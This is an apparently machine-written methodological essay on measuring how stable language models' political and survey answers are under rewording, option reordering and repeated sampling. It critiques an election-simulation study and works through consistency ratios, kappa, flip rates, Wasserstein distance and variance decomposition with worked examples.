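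The instructions tell the model to rely only on the profile and the information provided, so a model that follows them should change its answers when the information changes. If it returned 36.2 per cent every time, it would not be using most of its briefing.

A result from Georgia makes a large effect of content more believable. Zhou and colleagues deliberately slanted the briefing there against Harris, for example by questioning whether her proposals added up to a coherent economic strategy. With the same Qwen model, her support fell from 39.5 to 29.4 per cent. The supposedly neutral edits in Pennsylvania moved her support by more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the states differ, but it suggests that the Pennsylvania edits were not trivial.

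The other result comes from *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, in which Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters in Japan. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. They varied the voters' views rather than a briefing's description of the parties, so the parallel is loose, but the result does show that policy content can have very large effects on voting advice.

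### Two different results for Georgia

Zhou and colleagues report two sets of results for Georgia under what they describe as neutral context. One is from the experiment with slanted briefings, which used the long neutral briefing as a baseline. The other is from a full list of results by state and model.

| Model | Harris, baseline | Trump, baseline | Harris, full list | Trump, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
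| Qwen-Max-2024-04-28 | 39.52 | 49.55 | 43.13 | 45.00 |
| Qwen-Max-2024-09-19 | 51.37 | 35.28 | 47.90 | 33.63 |
| GPT-4o | 42.60 | 34.82 | 37.70 | 36.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.45 | 42.65 | 25.72 | 47.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.08 | 38.38 | 27.10 | 44.83 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40.93 | 42.50 | 30.20 | 45.80 |

Claude's result changes from a narrow Harris lead to a Trump lead of more than 21 points, and Gemini's winner also changes. If each result comes from 300 voters, the 18.7-point drop in Harris's support in Claude's results is far too large to be due to chance.

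The published paper doesn't explain the difference. In *ElectionFit* (2025), an anonymous draft of the same paper submitted for review, the caption for the full list attributes the results to a "reimplemented prompt", a phrase missing from the published caption. The published version also describes a shortened prompt that the researchers wrote to cut computing costs by removing "redundant context". The full list probably used that prompt.

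If so, the context wasn't redundant, at least for Claude and Gemini. The short prompt leaves out the 40-year high in inflation, the record border crossings and the cut in interest rates, among other things. This would be another comparison in which the amount of information changed even though the context was labelled neutral.

The draft also misreports the main finding. It gives the range of Democratic support as 29.9 to 58.6 per cent, but 29.9 is Trump's figure under variant 3. The published version corrects this, so its figures are the ones to cite.

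### Swapping the candidates' names

Zhou and colleagues ran a much cleaner test in the same paper. The model had to answer in JSON, a standard format that pairs each label with a value. They swapped the order of the two candidates in the format given in the prompt and changed nothing else. The order of labels in JSON has no meaning, so the two prompts mean exactly the same thing.

With Trump listed first, one simulated voter returned 0.3 for Trump, 0.5 for Harris and 0.2 for neither. With Harris listed first, the same voter returned 0.3 for Harris, 0.5 for Trump and 0.2 for neither. The candidate listed first got 0.3 both times, so the order of the names seems to have determined this voter's answer, and the candidates' policies made no visible difference.

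The paper gives two more examples of these "swing agents". An Asian woman of 75 or over gave Harris 0.7 when Trump came first and 0.3 when Harris did, while Trump stayed at 0.2 and the difference went to neither candidate. A white manager aged 35 to 44 favoured Harris by 0.55 to 0.35 when Trump came first, and gave each candidate 0.4 when Harris did. Only the first of the three agents switched from one candidate to the other, although the paper describes such voters as completely flipping their vote. In all three cases, Harris did worse when her name came first.

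These cases show that the order can change an answer, as option-order tests in other studies also find. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected these voters for their changed answers and don't report how many others changed or what happened to statewide support. Reversing two labels would reverse the election if the first voter were typical, but it would change the total by about one point at most if only three of 300 voters behaved like this.

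They also don't report rerunning the same prompt for these voters. They cite research showing that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, so a few reruns in each order would have been worthwhile.

### The attempted remedy

Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the instability with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the main prompt. They adapted it from a set of instructions called Thinking Claude. They told the model that it was "not an AI, but a professional in the given role", and asked it to let its thoughts flow freely and let emotions influence its thinking. They also suggested phrases for it to use, such as "Actually, wait a minute...".

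They report "minor improvements" with significant variability remaining, but give no figures. It isn't clear whether the improvements were in the briefings, the order of the names or both.

There are reasons to doubt that this approach could have worked well. The instructions don't tell the model to ignore the order of the labels. The voting prompt specifies JSON with no additional text, so unless the researchers changed that, the model couldn't write out the thinking the system prompt encourages. The role is also a poor fit, since many simulated voters are retired or otherwise out of work, and the simulation isn't meant to reproduce a professional's judgment.

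It's unclear whether the simulated voters' sensitivity to the briefings should be remedied. A system prompt that made them answer identically with and without the inflation figures would improve the stability score by making the simulation less sensitive to relevant facts.

### Variants that would test wording alone

A test of wording has to start from one fixed briefing. The researcher lists every claim in it and writes versions that make all of those claims about the same candidates, in the same order, and no others. Some sentences from the original could change like this:

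| Original | Possible rewording |
|---|---|
| "Inflation has decreased rapidly over the past year." | "Over the past year, inflation has fallen quickly." |
| "Trump promised the biggest mass deportations of undocumented migrants in US history." | "Trump pledged the largest mass deportations of undocumented migrants in the history of the United States." |
| "Harris has long supported abortion rights." | "Harris has been a supporter of abortion rights for a long time." |

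The variants keep "undocumented migrants" because replacing it with "illegal immigrants" would introduce a contested term. The original briefing uses both terms, which is another reason to settle the vocabulary before writing variants.

A reader could fairly compare the range from eight full rewordings of this kind with the published range. The same 300 voters should read every version, and the researcher should run one version twice to see how much the answers change when the wording stays the same.

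Eight briefings could also measure wording and information together. The researcher would write the briefing in two wordings, then prepare each wording with and without the background facts, and with and without the sentences about which voters a position might appeal to. This gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ briefings. If $D_{w,b,a}$ is Harris's support under wording $w$, with $b$ and $a$ marking whether the background and the audience sentences are present, the average effect of wording is

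$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b,a}\left(D_{2,b,a} - D_{1,b,a}\right).$$

Each difference in the sum compares two briefings with the same content. The four differences are also worth reporting separately, since a rise in one could cancel a fall in another. This design tries only one alternative wording, so a small effect wouldn't rule out larger effects from other wordings.

Either design also needs a control that reverses the meaning, such as swapping the candidates' positions on abortion while leaving their names in place. At least some answers should then change, though some voters might reasonably stick with a familiar name.

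Running every briefing with the names in both orders would double the number of answers to 4,800, plus the reruns. That is still a modest job, since Zhou and colleagues report that a small Llama model with their shortened prompt can simulate a state on a laptop in about an hour.

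## Running the test and scoring stability

In the redesigned Pennsylvania test, the same 300 voters would read every version of the briefing. This is a *crossed design*, in which the researcher gives the model every item in every variant and runs each prompt several times. With $I$ items, $V$ variants and $R$ repeats, the model produces $I \times V \times R$ answers, where $y_{ivr}$ is its answer to item $i$ in variant $v$ on repeat $r$.

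Pairing every template with every proposition separates the effect of the template from that of the topic. If one template were used only for economic propositions and another only for social ones, a difference in the answers could come from either. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight small models sort 4,000 news excerpts by topic, using four wordings of the instructions and running each wording three times. They used the three runs of the original wording to estimate how much the answers change by chance. It is safer to repeat every wording and make this estimate for each, since answers may vary more under some wordings than others.

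A model's answers to the same prompt can vary a lot by chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested how models would respond to international crises and ran each prompt five times. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation.

### Why repeat a prompt at temperature zero?

Repeating each prompt is useful even at temperature zero, the setting that Kamal and colleagues used to rule out chance, because identical prompts can still get different answers.

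The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a researcher can't control. The scores for possible next words therefore shift slightly between runs, and when two words are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

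According to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens (word pieces). A test that uses only a single-digit answer is therefore probably less affected by this variation than one that grades essays or lets the model reason before it answers.

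How much a model's answers vary between runs at temperature zero depends on the model. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, six of the systems gave identical answers in every run at that setting, and the least consistent one matched itself in 91.7 per cent of runs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models decided which research papers to include in a literature review, with five runs at temperature zero. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 1.0 for a Llama model and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

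*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical differences matter for words with a probability of about 0.2 to 0.8 and are negligible near 0 or 1. Answers in that middle range could also be the easiest for a small wording effect to flip. Without repeats, a researcher could easily confuse a flip caused by numerical differences with one caused by wording.

Server conditions can also differ between variants. For example, traffic may change if a researcher runs one variant in the morning and another in the afternoon. Servers may also store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it for the next prompt that begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this reuse by sending every request alone, so that other users' traffic could not interfere. Shuffling all the prompts and their repeats into one random order prevents such conditions from favouring a particular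 variant.

Some services don't offer temperature zero. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that claude-sonnet-5 and gpt-5.6-terra reject any temperature other than the default. If a model runs on the researcher's own computer, the researcher can read the probability of each listed answer directly instead of sampling. Huang and colleagues did this in one of their experiments, rescaling the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 to add up to one. The rescaling removes any sign that the model was more likely to write something else, such as a refusal.

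### Option order and labels

Models often choose an option because of its position or label. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, reordering the options changed answers far more than any rewording did.

The simplest solution is to use one order and one set of labels throughout, but the result then applies only to that arrangement. The alternative is to run every variant equally often with each order. For an agreement scale, that means using only the normal order and its reverse, since any other order would be confusing.

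Even when option order is balanced, the results for each order need to be checked separately. A model that always picks the first option would agree in half of its answers to every variant, so its average stance would be exactly neutral and perfectly stable even though its answers didn't depend on the items.

### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may refuse, argue both sides, or write something the scoring program can't read, and these are different outcomes. In *GYROval*, the program found only 51 explicit refusals, and most of the missing answers were blank or unreadable.

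Maiti and Chowdhury show how much it matters how researchers treat such answers. They required models to reply in JSON, and one Qwen model produced readable JSON in 98.6 per cent of replies to the original instructions but only 31.2 per cent of replies to one paraphrase. When they also searched the malformed replies for a topic label, they found that the model's choice of topic had stayed largely the same. Counting every malformed reply as a changed answer would have made the model's judgments look very unstable.

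Dropping unusable answers creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model agrees with an item in three variants and refuses in two. Kamal and colleagues count only valid answers, so their consistency ratio would be $3/3 = 1$. Counting refusal as its own category would give $3/5 = 0.6$. The second figure is better for measuring whether wording changes what a user sees. It makes sense to calculate the score both ways and report how many answers of each kind every variant produced.

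Another approach is to repeat the question until the model gives a valid answer. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) did this in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, with a limit of 125 attempts. This fills every cell of the design, but the results then cover only the attempts in which the model answered.

### The scores and their blind spots

Most scores need one stance per variant, so the researcher first combines the repeats, either by taking the most common answer or by averaging.

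#### Consistency ratio

The consistency ratio is the share of an item's variants that receive its most common answer:

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},$$

where $n_i(y)$ is the number of variants with answer $y$ and $N_i$ is the number of valid variants. A change from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers it as much as a change from "agree" to "strongly disagree".

The ratio also has a minimum that depends on the design. With two options and three variants, at least two of the answers must match, so it can't fall below 2/3. In general, with $K$ options,

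$$C_i \ge \frac{\lceil N_i / K \rceil}{N_i},$$

where $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ means rounding up to a whole number. The table gives this minimum for four designs, along with the average ratio for a model that answers every variant at random.

| Options | Variants | Lowest possible ratio | Average with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
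| 4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Ratios from different designs are therefore not comparable. Coin flips would produce a ratio of 0.75 in the first design, but the same ratio would indicate considerable stability in the last.

#### Pairwise agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of variants that receive the same answer:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_y n_i(y)\,[n_i(y) - 1]}{N_i (N_i - 1)}.$$

Random answers give an average of $1/K$ however many variants there are, so this score is easier to compare across studies that use the same number of options. Like the consistency ratio, it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are.

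Some researchers, including Maiti and Chowdhury, compare the answer to each paraphrase only with the answer to the original prompt, so the result depends heavily on that one prompt. If three paraphrases get the same answer and the original gets a different one, agreement is 0 out of 3 when measured against the original, but 3 out of 6 when measured over all pairs.

Chance also lowers agreement. Suppose wording has no effect, and a model agrees with an item 60 per cent of the time under every wording. Single runs of two different wordings then match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Two runs of the same prompt would match equally often, so agreement between repeats is the right baseline.

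#### Flip rate with a neutral band

A model that hovers around neutral can change sides without changing much. Huang and colleagues handled this by requiring a clear stance before counting a flip. For each prompt, they converted the 30 seven-point answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the 30 answers. A stance was clear only if the whole interval lay outside a neutral band from −0.1 to 0.1. Their flip rate for variants with the same meaning is

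$$F = \frac{\text{pairs with clear stances on opposite sides}}{\text{pairs in which both stances are clear}}.$$

The flip rate leaves out every pair with an unclear stance, so it doesn't count a change from firm agreement to indecision. It also depends on the number of repeats, because more repeats narrow the intervals and allow more pairs to be included. A flip rate should therefore be reported with the share of pairs excluded and the number that went from clear to unclear.

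#### Cohen's kappa

For two variants compared across all the items, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how common each answer is.

Kappa can be very low when nearly every answer is the same. Kunievsky and Evans had two people judge whether 200 paraphrases preserved the original request. The judges agreed on 89 per cent of them, but because they accepted 95 and 91 per cent respectively, chance alone would have produced agreement of

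$$p_e = 0.95 \times 0.91 + 0.05 \times 0.09 = 0.869.$$

That makes kappa only about 0.16. A model that agrees with almost everything could get a similarly low kappa even if rewording rarely changes its answers. If it gives one and the same answer to all items under both variants, kappa is $0/0$, which is undefined.

#### Range across variants

If $T_v$ is the total score or vote share under variant $v$, the range is

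$$\max_v T_v - \min_v T_v.$$

The 22.4-point gap in Pennsylvania is a range. A range is easy to understand and shows how far a published result could have moved, but it tends to grow with the number of variants even if wording has no effect. When the totals vary only through normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is about $1.7\sigma$ for three variants and $3.1\sigma$ for ten. The range also doesn't show changes in individual answers that cancel out in the total.

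#### Wasserstein distance

For answers on a scale, the *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the answers to one variant would have to move to match the answers to another. If $P(d)$ and $Q(d)$ are the shares of answers at or below point $d$ under the two variants, then on a seven-point scale

$$W_1 = \sum_{d=1}^{6} |P(d) - Q(d)|.$$

Moving every answer up by one point gives a distance of 1. If one variant produces only 4s and the other produces half 1s and half 7s, the averages are the same but the distance is 3.

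The distance treats every step on the scale as equal, so going from 3 to 5 counts the same as going from 5 to 7, although only the first crosses from disagreement to agreement. It can't be negative, so chance differences between two samples push it up. Measuring the distance between two sets of responses to the same prompt shows roughly how much of it is noise.

### Separating items, wordings and chance

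None of these scores shows how the effect of wording compares with the other reasons that answers differ. Kunievsky and Evans split the total variance of a model's numerical answers into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(E[y \mid i]\big)}_{\text{between items}} + \underbrace{E_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_v\big(E[y \mid i, v]\big)\big]}_{\text{between wordings of one item}} + \underbrace{E_{i,v}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid i, v)\big]}_{\text{between repeats of one prompt}}.$$

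$E$ means the average, and a vertical bar means "given". The first part is large when the model answers different items differently, as it should. The second measures sensitivity to wording, and the third measures sampling noise. Dividing each part by the total gives its share. Across the five models they tested on open-ended estimates, such as how long people wait for various services, the average shares were about 39 per cent for differences between items, 16 per cent for wording and 46 per cent for sampling noise.

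A researcher can't observe $E[y \mid i, v]$, the model's true average answer to a prompt, and has to estimate it from $R$ repeats. The estimates vary by chance, which makes the wordings look more different than they are. If $\bar{y}_{iv}$ is the average of the repeats, $\mu_{iv}$ is the true average, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between repeats, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}_{iv}) \approx \operatorname{Var}(\mu_{iv}) + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}.$$

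When every item has the same number of variants and every prompt the same number of repeats, the correction is simple subtraction. Let $S_R$ be the average variance between repeats, $S_A$ the average variance between the variant means of an item, and $S_I$ the variance between item means, all calculated as sample variances (dividing by one less than the number of values). The corrected estimates are

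$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = S_R, \qquad \hat\sigma_A^2 = S_A - \frac{S_R}{R}, \qquad \hat\sigma_I^2 = S_I - \frac{S_A}{V}.$$

If a subtraction gives a negative number, it is usually set to zero. Kunievsky and Evans instead fit a statistical model that serves the same purpose and also handles unequal numbers of answers. Huang and colleagues applied the decomposition to political statements without the subtraction, but with 30 repeats, subtracting would have changed their wording variances by at most about 0.005.

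Shares can be misleading when comparing questionnaires, because a more varied set of items raises the first share and lowers the second even if rewording changes each answer as much as before. Huang and colleagues therefore also report $\sqrt{2\sigma_A^2}$, the typical difference between two wordings of an item, in points on the answer scale.

The decomposition also doesn't show whether a template shifts all answers in the same direction or shifts some to the right and others to the left. A crossed design can separate the two by estimating one effect for each template and another for each combination of template and item.

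Variance makes no sense for answers without an order, such as a choice among several candidates. For these, Kunievsky and Evans use *entropy*, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is zero when the answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. The three parts are then

$$H(y) = \big[H(y) - H(y \mid i)\big] + \big[H(y \mid i) - H(y \mid i, v)\big] + H(y \mid i, v).$$

They calculate the wording and sampling parts directly from the observed frequencies, without correcting for noise, so the wording part will be too large when there are few repeats. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes a similar split for free text by comparing embeddings of the answers.

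### A worked example

Here is a small invented data set with four items, three variants and four repeats. The model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreeing always counts as right-wing, so the average answer is also the political score.

| Item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 |
| B | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
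| C | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| D | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 6, 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The model scores exactly in the centre under all three variants, but variant 3 reverses its stance on two of the four items, C and D. Every stance is clear by Huang and colleagues' rule, because all the repeats of each prompt fall on the same side of neutral.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
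|---|---|---|
| Range of the average stance | 4 − 4 | 0 |
| Consistency ratio | (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 | 0.83 |
| Pairwise agreement | (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4 | 0.67 |
| Flip rate, variant 1 against 2 and 3 | 2 of 8 pairs | 25% |
| Flip rate, variant 1 against 3 | 2 of 4 pairs | 50% |
| Kappa, variant 1 against 3 | (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance, variant 1 against 3, averaged over items | (0 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 4 | 2 |

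C and D both have the lowest consistency ratio possible in this design, so a ratio of 0.83 is less reassuring than it sounds. Kappa is 0 because variants 1 and 3 agree no more often than two unrelated sets of answers would. The two flip rates differ only because the first includes variant 2, which changed nothing.

The Wasserstein distance has to be calculated for each item separately. Pooling all the answers to variant 1 and comparing them with all the answers to variant 3 gives a distance of 0, because both pools contain exactly the same numbers.

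For the variance decomposition, the repeats of each prompt have a variance of $S_R = 2/3$. The variant means of C are 6, 6 and 2, with a variance of 5.33. D has the same variance, and A and B have none, so $S_A = 2.67$. The item means are 6, 2, 4.67 and 3.33, which gives $S_I = 2.96$. The corrected values are

$$\hat\sigma_R^2 = 0.67, \qquad \hat\sigma_A^2 = 2.67 - \frac{0.67}{4} = 2.50, \qquad \hat\sigma_I^2 = 2.96 - \frac{2.67}{3} = 2.07.$$

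Wording accounts for 48 per cent of the variance, items for 40 per cent and chance for 13 per cent (the total is 101 because of rounding). The typical difference between two wordings of an item is $\sqrt{2 \times 2.50} \approx 2.2$ points. None of this effect is common to all the items, so the political score stayed at 4.

### Stable totals in real benchmarks

The same cancellation happens in real data. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) gave eight models factual questions, with and without 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front. They used ten such texts and collected 20 answers to each question in each condition. The made-up words contained no information, so they should not have affected the answers.

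If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the probability of answering question $i$ correctly, averaged over the ten texts, the change in the benchmark total is the average of $\Delta_i$. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the average size of the change regardless of direction,

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|,$$

as well as the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

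On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy changed by 0.0 percentage points because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 points, and in the worst-affected tenth it fell by 19.7 points.

Because $\mathcal{I}$ uses absolute values, positive and negative differences don't cancel, so sampling noise alone would make it greater than zero. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew artificial "with" and "without" groups from the answers given without the extra text. Differences between these groups could only be due to chance, so the researchers subtracted the average difference from the observed value. The figures above include this correction. A researcher testing wording could do the same with answers from repeated runs of the original prompt.

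The measure still misses some instability. $\Delta_i$ is an average over ten texts, so a question that gets easier after one text and harder after another can look unaffected. That would be a problem in a wording test, where two variants might shift answers to the same item in opposite directions.

The affected questions also varied from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro. If the same is true of political items, a researcher can't assume that items fragile for one model will be fragile for another. The result may not apply to political items, because this experiment added irrelevant text rather than rewording the questions, and its questions had correct answers. Still, the experiment shows that a stable total is weak evidence of stable answers.

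### How many items, variants and repeats?

Repeats and variants reduce different kinds of error. Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's average stance on one item across all reasonable wordings. If the variants are a random sample of those wordings, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{VR}.$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. With the variances from the worked example, three variants with four repeats each give a standard error of 0.94 points. Running each variant 1,000 times would reduce it only to 0.91. Running twelve variants once each would take the same 12 answers as three variants with four repeats, but would give a standard error of 0.51.

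*GYROval* shows that repeating scenarios at temperature zero can add little information. The researchers ran each scenario 30 or 50 times and collected 6,338 to 11,200 answers per model. The runs were nearly identical, so by the researchers' calculation each model's answers were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones, about one per scenario.

One answer per prompt is too few to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Kunievsky and Evans advise collecting 20 to 30 answers per prompt when variances are calculated without a correction. With their correction, cutting the number from 25 to 5 barely changed the results, and the share due to wording stayed at about 16 per cent. Five answers per prompt may therefore be enough for an average over many items, but they are too few to establish that a particular item flipped. If a model agrees half the time, the standard error of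 its measured agreement is about 22 percentage points with five answers and 9 with 30.

The number of variants determines how likely the test is to find a wording that matters. If a fraction $q$ of all reasonable wordings would flip an item, the probability that $V$ randomly chosen variants all miss it is

$$(1 - q)^V.$$

If one in ten neutral rewordings changes the model's output ($q = 0.1$), a test with three variants misses the instability 73 per cent of the time, and a test with ten misses it 35 per cent of the time. Bringing that risk below 5 per cent takes 29 variants. Even more may be necessary if they all come from a single paraphrasing model, because they probably resemble each other.

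The number of items limits how precisely a researcher can estimate a rate across a questionnaire. If 10 per cent of the 62 Political Compass items flip, the standard error of the estimated flip rate for similar items is about 4 percentage points. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole items, with all their variants and repeats, because the items are the independent units rather than the individual answers. When a template shifts every answer in the same direction, researchers need more templates, not more items, to find out whether that shift is typical.

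A small pilot can provide rough estimates of the three variances, which show where extra answers would help most. For the Political Compass Test, ten variants with five repeats in both option orders would take $62 \times 10 \times 5 \times 2 = 6{,}200$ answers. If the budget is smaller, it is usually better to cut repeats to two or three before cutting any variants.

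## How far single answers move when the wording changes

Most individual answers stay the same after a neutral rewording. Estimates of how many change range from almost none to more than half, partly because researchers reworded different parts of the prompt and counted changes differently.

### Early results

In *Yes, no, maybe?* (2024), Patrick Haller, Jannis Vamvas and Lena Jäger gave models many paraphrases of Political Compass items. According to Huang and colleagues, some paraphrases changed the answers greatly and even reversed the decision. In later work on Swiss voting questions, Haller and colleagues generated 50 paraphrases per question, far more than the handful used in most studies.

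*The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs and values. It counted a question as inconsistent if even one of the eight answers differed, and 56.3 per cent of the questions met that definition. Fewer prompts would have given a lower figure. Most of the changes were small. For 95.5 per cent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it.

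*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared changes known to sway people in surveys with changes that shouldn't sway anyone. All nine models' answers shifted significantly after the changes that shouldn't matter, and larger models weren't consistently more stable.

Ceron and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt from six models. The table shows Cohen's kappa between answers to 50 original statements and answers to their rewrites, with the students' scores for comparison. The last column shows the share of all 239 statements that received the same answer under all six templates. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

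| Model | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same answer in six templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 35.9% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 66.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 51.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 82.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 74.8% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | – |

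If a model agreed with half of all statements, a kappa of 0.89 would mean that it kept its answer on about 95 per cent of paraphrases, and a kappa of −0.36 would mean that it kept its answer on 32 per cent of negations, where it should have switched. On the same assumption, the students would have kept their answers on roughly 15 per cent of negations. Llama 2 70B therefore matched people on paraphrases but fell well short of them on negations. Some of its consistency may come from reacting to a statement's topic rather than to what the statement proposes.

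GPT-3.5 gave the most consistent answers across templates, but it was no more consistent than Flan-T5 11B when the statement itself changed. Testing one part of the prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens when another part changes. The template column also needs to be read carefully, because the six templates don't all ask the same question.

### Paraphrasing the question

In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. The questions covered technology, public policy, work and education, so only some were political. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither" at temperature zero. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had average consistency ratios of about 0.90 to 0.91, meaning roughly one answer in ten differed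 from the most common answer to its question. Random answers to five paraphrases would score about 0.56. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were less consistent.

The figure of one in ten probably overstates the effect of wording. Only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases, and the example they printed includes some doubtful ones. The original asks whether higher education "should be provided at no cost to students", while one paraphrase asks whether it would "be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden". A financial burden can include rent as well as tuition, and a person can think free tuition is fair but unaffordable.

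Kappa differs much more between the models, at 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier ones and about 0.31 for the other two. Alhetelah and Ahmad interpret the low values as greater sensitivity to paraphrasing, but kappa also falls when a model gives the same answer to most prompts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B gave the same answer as each other to 92.9 per cent of the prompts, as they would if both said yes to nearly everything. The share of each answer would show which explanation is right, but Alhetelah and Ahmad don't report it.

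Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on 62 World Values Survey questions. They changed the prompts in ten ways and ran every prompt 25 times, for a total of 167,400 responses. A question counted as fully robust if the changed prompt produced exactly the same distribution of answers as the original. The table shows the percentage of fully robust questions for four of the changes.

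| Model | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Options reversed | Paraphrase with options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 66 | 50 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 55 | 69 | 24 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71 | 53 | 53 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 53 | 68 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 | 44 | 32 | 40 |
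| Yi-1.5 6B | 65 | 29 | 47 | 29 |

These figures use a much stricter standard than the consistency of 90 per cent, because one different answer in 25 is enough to fail. A model whose answers vary from run to run would often fail even if the prompt stayed the same. The two smallest Llama models varied a lot, so their low scores must include a good deal of sampling noise. A second set of 25 answers to the original prompts would have shown how much.

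In every model except Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the whole question changed the answers more than replacing five of its words with synonyms did. On average, paraphrasing also changed them slightly more than typing errors did. This may be because models are sensitive to sentence structure, or because a paraphrase changes more of the text and so is more likely to alter the meaning. Rupprecht and colleagues checked their rewrites by hand, but they acknowledge that several human raters would have made the check more reliable.

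### Changing only the grammar

Huang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of sentence structure, because their grammatical rewrites keep most of the vocabulary. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table shows the typical shift, in points on the seven-point scale, between an original statement and each kind of rewrite, calculated from their published variances.

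| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| It-cleft | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Support verb | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Huang and colleagues describe the shifts as roughly half a point to over one point. That fits three of the models, but Qwen3 14B's answers shifted by less than half a point under two of the rewrites. Very little of this is due to chance, since each average comes from 30 answers. Clefts caused the largest shift in every model, perhaps because they add emphasis. The small effect of support verbs is less informative, because only about half of the statements have that form.

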